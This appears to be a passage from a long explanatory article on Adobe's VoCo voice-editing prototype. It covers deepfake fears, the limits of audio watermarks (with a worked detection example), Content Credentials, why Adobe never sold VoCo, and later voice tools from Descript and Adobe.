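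Journalists linked VoCo to deepfakes from the beginning. *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked* (Cole, 2017), the article that brought the videos to wide attention, compared them to "the Adobe tool that can make people say anything" and to Face2Face, a 2016 program that let a user control the face of a person in an existing video. Bilton had already paired VoCo with Face2Face because together they suggested a future in which anyone could fake both a person's voice and face. VoCo's memorable demonstration and simple comparison to Photoshop made it a convenient example of audio forgery. A 2019 Diplomatic Courier article on deepfakes used VoCo's critics as its starting point and said the technology had gone beyond their worst nightmares.

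Jordan Peele, who had joked on Adobe's stage that Jin was a demon, later made one of the best-known warnings. In April 2018, he and BuzzFeed released a video in which Obama appears to insult Trump and then urges viewers to be careful about what they trust online. It had more than 4.8 million views by September, according to Fortune's *How Faking Videos Became Easy* (2018). Peele's production company made the visuals with Adobe After Effects and FakeApp, a face-swapping program, according to ACMI's *Jordan Peele's fake news PSA with Barack Obama*. Peele, a skilled impressionist, performed Obama's voice himself rather than synthesizing it.

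There is no documented case of anyone using VoCo to deceive people. The people behind the face-swapped videos and the later election and fraud cases used other tools, and Adobe kept VoCo inside its research department.

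## Adobe's promise of watermarks, and why VoCo was never sold

Adobe responded to the fears of forgery by saying it was looking for ways to detect VoCo's edits. On stage, Jin told Peele not to worry. "We actually have researched how to prevent forgery," he said, according to Archer News. "Think about watermarking and detection." An audio watermark is a signal in a recording that listeners do not notice but a matching detector can find. Jin did not explain how VoCo's watermark would work.

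He had been more cautious at the press preview, where reporters asked about security. ITBusiness.ca quoted him as hoping that users would have the "personal constraint" not to misuse the software. If people were determined to misuse it, he said, the team would "have to find a way to protect the feature and detect its use", which suggests that they had not yet found one.

Adobe told the BBC that it was researching ways to detect the use of VoCo, according to *Adobe Voco 'Photoshop-for-voice' arouses controversy*, Amwal Al Ghad's reprint of the BBC's report. The Register reported this as a claim by Adobe that watermarks "will be used" to settle whether a recording was authentic. Both Jin's remarks and Adobe's comment to the BBC were less definite.

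### What the researchers had tried by 2017

Jin described two methods to Princeton Info in 2017. One was an inaudible "fingerprint" in every word VoCo synthesized, which only a computer could extract. He thought this was the best approach and said that filtering the word would not remove the fingerprint. But the team had not started work on it or tested it. Adobe does not appear to have ever published a design for a VoCo watermark.

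The other method was a detector that needed no hidden signal. The researchers trained a neural network on many edited and unedited words to recognise the traces that editing leaves in the sound wave. Jin said this was "pretty effective" in the laboratory, even on words that someone had re-recorded and inserted by hand, but he gave no error rates. In the same interview, Finkelstein said automatic detection was something the team "may also want to work on", so the experiments were probably at an early stage. A detector trained on VoCo's stitched words might also have missed words generated by Deep-VoCo, which contained no joins.

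Finkelstein defended the project mainly by arguing that people would get used to it. He compared the reaction to VoCo with the outcry over the February 1982 cover of *National Geographic*, for which the magazine had moved two Egyptian pyramids closer together to fit the page. That was eight years before Adobe released Photoshop, which supports his point that such worries are as old as digital editing. But people got used to altered photographs partly by trusting photographs less, and Borges Rey feared that they would come to trust recordings less too.

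### Why a short word is hard to watermark

A simple watermark shows the difficulty with Jin's plan to mark only the synthesized words. This example is an illustration, not Adobe's design.

Digital audio is a list of numbers, called samples, that trace the sound wave. To mark a recording x, the software creates a secret pattern w, a random list of +1s and −1s as long as the recording. It multiplies the pattern by a small number α, so that nobody hears it, and adds the result to the sound:

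y = x + αw

The detector knows the pattern. It multiplies each sample of the marked recording y by the matching +1 or −1 and takes the average over all N samples:

average of y·w = average of x·w + α

The last term is exactly α because +1 and −1 both give 1 when squared. The speech is unrelated to the random pattern, so the average of x·w is close to zero, though rarely exactly zero. Its typical size (standard deviation) is the sound level divided by the square root of N. A longer recording makes this chance variation smaller, while the mark stays the same size.

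Suppose the sound level is 0.1, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1, α is 0.002, and the recording has 16,000 samples a second. Ten seconds of marked speech contain 160,000 samples, so the standard deviation is 0.1 ÷ 400, or 0.00025. The mark is 8 times as large, which would almost never happen by chance.

An inserted word might last half a second, which is only 8,000 samples. At that length, the standard deviation rises to about 0.0011, and the mark is only 1.8 times as large. An unmarked half-second would score that high by chance nearly 4% of the time.

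The detector would also have to find the word. If it averaged over ten seconds in which only half a second carried the mark, the mark would shrink to 0.4 standard deviations and be lost in chance variation. If it checked each half-second separately, it would make 20 checks, and about half of all unmarked ten-second recordings would score 1.8 or more at least once and so look edited.

Adobe could have made the mark stronger, but to reach 8 standard deviations in half a second, it would have had to be about four and a half times louder, and listeners would have been more likely to hear it as hiss. Adobe could instead have marked the full length of every file VoCo saved. This mark would have been easy to detect, but it would not have shown which word had changed, and a podcaster's file with one corrected slip would have carried the same mark as a forger's.

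Jin suggested keeping the details of the fingerprint secret, like a password, but then a court or newspaper would have to ask Adobe to check each recording. If Adobe instead gave everyone the detector, forgers could keep altering a file until the detector no longer found the mark.

Current audio watermarks are much better than this simple one. Most use one neural network to add the mark and another to find it, and some can locate marked passages shorter than a second. The marks are generally easy to detect in clean files and after mild noise or ordinary compression. They are harder to detect after someone changes the pitch or speed, or passes the sound through a neural codec, a program that compresses speech and then regenerates it. Jin expected that only an expert in audio editing could remove VoCo's fingerprint, but anyone can run such a codec.

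### Recordings that carry no mark

Even a watermark that nobody could remove would mark only audio made with software that added it. Jin acknowledged in 2017 that other people could build their own VoCo without the watermark, since he and his colleagues had published their method. IEEE Spectrum raised the same objection to watermarks on synthetic media in general.

The Register worried that people might now dismiss a genuine recording because it had no watermark. Its example was Sam Allardyce, who had lost his job as England football manager that September after undercover reporters recorded him. As Jin described it, the watermark would appear only on synthesized words, so its absence would be no reason to dismiss a recording. But a fake made with other software would have no watermark either, so a missing one would not show whether a recording was genuine.

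A mark on synthesized words would also miss some of the most damaging edits. Jin's first edit on stage only moved the word "wife", and deleting "not" from a sentence adds no sound that could carry a mark. *A New Approach to Voice Authenticity* argues for this reason against sorting audio into "fake" and "real". Its examples include a video of the US politician Nancy Pelosi, slowed down to make her seem drunk. Journalists and podcasters also often cut recordings for honest reasons such as length.

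The alternative is to label genuine recordings. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman suggested to Radiolab that every authentic video might carry a code, and that people would then believe only videos that had one. Adobe later pursued a related idea. In November 2019, it announced the Content Authenticity Initiative with The New York Times Company and Twitter. The project led to Content Credentials, signed information attached to a media file that records where it came from and how someone edited it. The initiative addressed a problem that VoCo had made vivid, but VoCo did not necessarily prompt it.

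Content Credentials can support an honest person's account of a file, but they are much weaker against a dishonest person, who can remove the information before passing the file on. Dana Rao, then Adobe's general counsel, suggested that they could help people recognise real photographs if every maker of AI image generators adopted them, according to Fortune (2024). Critics told the magazine that forgers could also manipulate the information to make an AI image look real. Fortune also reported that an artist had complained on Adobe's forum that Content Credentials had wrongly labelled a picture as AI-made and that the label could not be removed. A similar false label on a voice recording could discredit a truthful witness.

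Adobe eventually released an invisible watermark, but for images. Its Content Authenticity app attaches Content Credentials to an image and also hides a watermark in the pixels, Creative Boom reported when the app entered public testing. The watermark is meant to remain in the image whatever anyone does to the file.

### Why Adobe did not sell VoCo

Adobe has not publicly explained why VoCo never became a product. The two discussions in Adobe's user forum that people usually cite do not establish the common claim that the company never meant to release it.

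In *Beta Testing #VoCo* (2016), a freelance audio editor named Herman asked to try the software a few days after the demonstration. An Adobe employee with the username "_durin_", evidently the product manager Durin Gleaves, replied that VoCo was "still a research prototype" and that Adobe had "not yet" planned to release it in any product. This left a later release open, as did another reply, in which he promised to spread the word "if and when we have something available to test".

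The people closest to VoCo hoped that Adobe would sell it. Gleaves told Radiolab that making life easier for film and television editors was "our hope right now", although VoCo was "still very much contained to research". He said this in 2017 or earlier, since CereProc's *Fake news, VoCo, Obama and Hillary Clinton* (2017) mentions the programme. Finkelstein told Princeton Info that he did not know which Adobe product, if any, might include VoCo, but hoped that one would. Jin said, "In time, we will finally make it happen," and expected this to take "quite a few years".

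Sneaks projects often went no further than the demonstration. Steve Hammond, a senior director at Adobe, said that only about 60% of what the company showed in Sneaks reached a product, according to Dentsu. He was referring to the Sneaks session at Adobe Summit, the company's marketing conference, so the figure for MAX may differ. Still, a project could go unreleased without anyone deciding to suppress it.

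The idea that Adobe held VoCo back for legal or ethical reasons comes mainly from a forum member called SteveG, whom the site labels a "Community Expert", not an employee. In *Is Adobe VoCo dead ?* (2018), SteveG wrote of a "strong suspicion" that Adobe's lawyers would have stopped VoCo because the company might be liable for the harm it caused. He also thought Adobe might fear a backlash from voice actors who would lose work. As evidence, he pointed out that no Adobe developer had corrected him. But companies often ignore speculation about unreleased products, so the developers' silence does not confirm his suspicion.

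Other forum members had different theories, though nobody offered inside knowledge. One thought market research had probably shown too little demand. Another believed Adobe feared for its reputation and was waiting for a small start-up to make such software seem normal.

B&T's *Adobe Sneak Previews New Deep Fake Capability Prototype* (2024) is more definite. According to the article, Adobe showed software at MAX in 2019 that could make anyone's voice say whatever the user typed, then "buried" it after a backlash. B&T gives no source. The description closely fits VoCo except for the year and the amount of audio required, 30 seconds instead of 20 minutes. The writer may have misremembered VoCo's details.

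Adobe knew about the controversy. On 18 January 2017, Adobe Research published a short post, *Peek behind the Sneaks*, subtitled "Controversy and Opportunity in Innovation". It describes what VoCo does, cheerfully compares this to "Photoshopping", and refers readers to a longer article about the dispute. It does not announce that Adobe had shelved the project or changed its plans.

Adobe's other actions do not suggest that it was trying to bury the technology. Its scientists published the method with Princeton in July 2017, eight months after the demonstration, and in July 2019 Adobe and Princeton received a joint US patent on inserting and replacing words in recorded narration. Adobe may still have been legally cautious about a product, since selling a voice editor to millions of customers carries more risk than publishing a paper about one. The patent also does not show that Adobe still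 planned a release in 2019, because companies patent many inventions they never sell.

The technical explanation has the best evidence, at least for the first two years. VoCo was still unreliable, and Jin told Princeton Info that it needed a lot more work before anyone could use it in a real project. By 2018, Jin had replaced the stitching method with neural networks, so a finished version of the 2016 program would already have been out of date.

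But technical limits cannot explain why Adobe did not sell a better version once neural networks had solved most of these problems. Adobe may have been cautious, seen weak demand or had other priorities, but none of its public statements settles the matter.

### What other companies sold, and what Adobe did next

Adobe's decision not to sell VoCo left the market to other companies. In April 2017, five months after the VoCo demonstration, Lyrebird announced that it could copy a voice from one minute of audio. Mirra noted in 2018 that other companies were starting to make similar products that worked faster. In September 2019, Descript, which makes a transcript-based audio editor, bought Lyrebird and introduced Overdub, a feature that let users type a missing word and hear it in their own voice. This was very close to what Jin had shown on stage.

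Descript's main safeguard was to require speakers to read a consent statement aloud before it would build their voice. This check can prevent a fake, whereas a watermark only helps people recognise one afterwards. The same check would have made VoCo less convenient for some of its intended users, such as a film editor who wants to change an actor's line without calling the actor back.

VoCo is therefore a weak example of a company holding back a dangerous technology. Adobe never said that it was, and it helped to publish instructions that a competent programmer could follow. Keeping VoCo out of its widely used editing programs may have delayed casual misuse a little, but it did not keep the capability from the public for long. When a Radiolab host asked Jon Klein, a former president of CNN's US network, whether part of him wanted to squash this kind of research, he replied, "Well, sure,"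 but he thought that Russian or American intelligence agencies would develop it anyway.

Adobe did release the less controversial half of what VoCo could do, though the feature did not come from VoCo. In 2023, it added text-based editing to Premiere Pro, its video editor, so that users could cut and rearrange footage through a transcript. The feature rearranges words people have said and does not create new ones. Adobe Research traces it to more than ten years of work with Maneesh Agrawala, a professor at Stanford, which included a transcript-based editor for audio stories.

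Adobe began demonstrating synthetic voices again at about the same time. Project Dub Dub Dub, a Sneaks demonstration from 2023, translated the speech in a video into other languages while keeping the speaker's voice. At Adobe Summit in March 2024, an Adobe engineer presented an advertisement that mixed real footage of himself with a computer-generated version of his face and voice, according to B&T. Adobe has since added dubbing and speech generation to Firefly, its family of generative AI tools.

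These tools give a forger less freedom than VoCo would have. A dubbing program imitates a real person, but it takes the content from what that person said. Firefly's speech generator reads whatever the user types, but it was introduced with ready-made voices, so it did not need a recording of a particular person. Adobe also relies on Content Credentials to label Firefly's output, and these have the weaknesses described by the critics quoted in Fortune.

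In October 2025, Adobe returned to the idea Jin had demonstrated nine years earlier. Project Clean Take, another Sneaks experiment, can change the emotion in a recorded line and replace words while keeping the speaker's voice. Adobe presented it, like VoCo, as a research project with no promise of a release.
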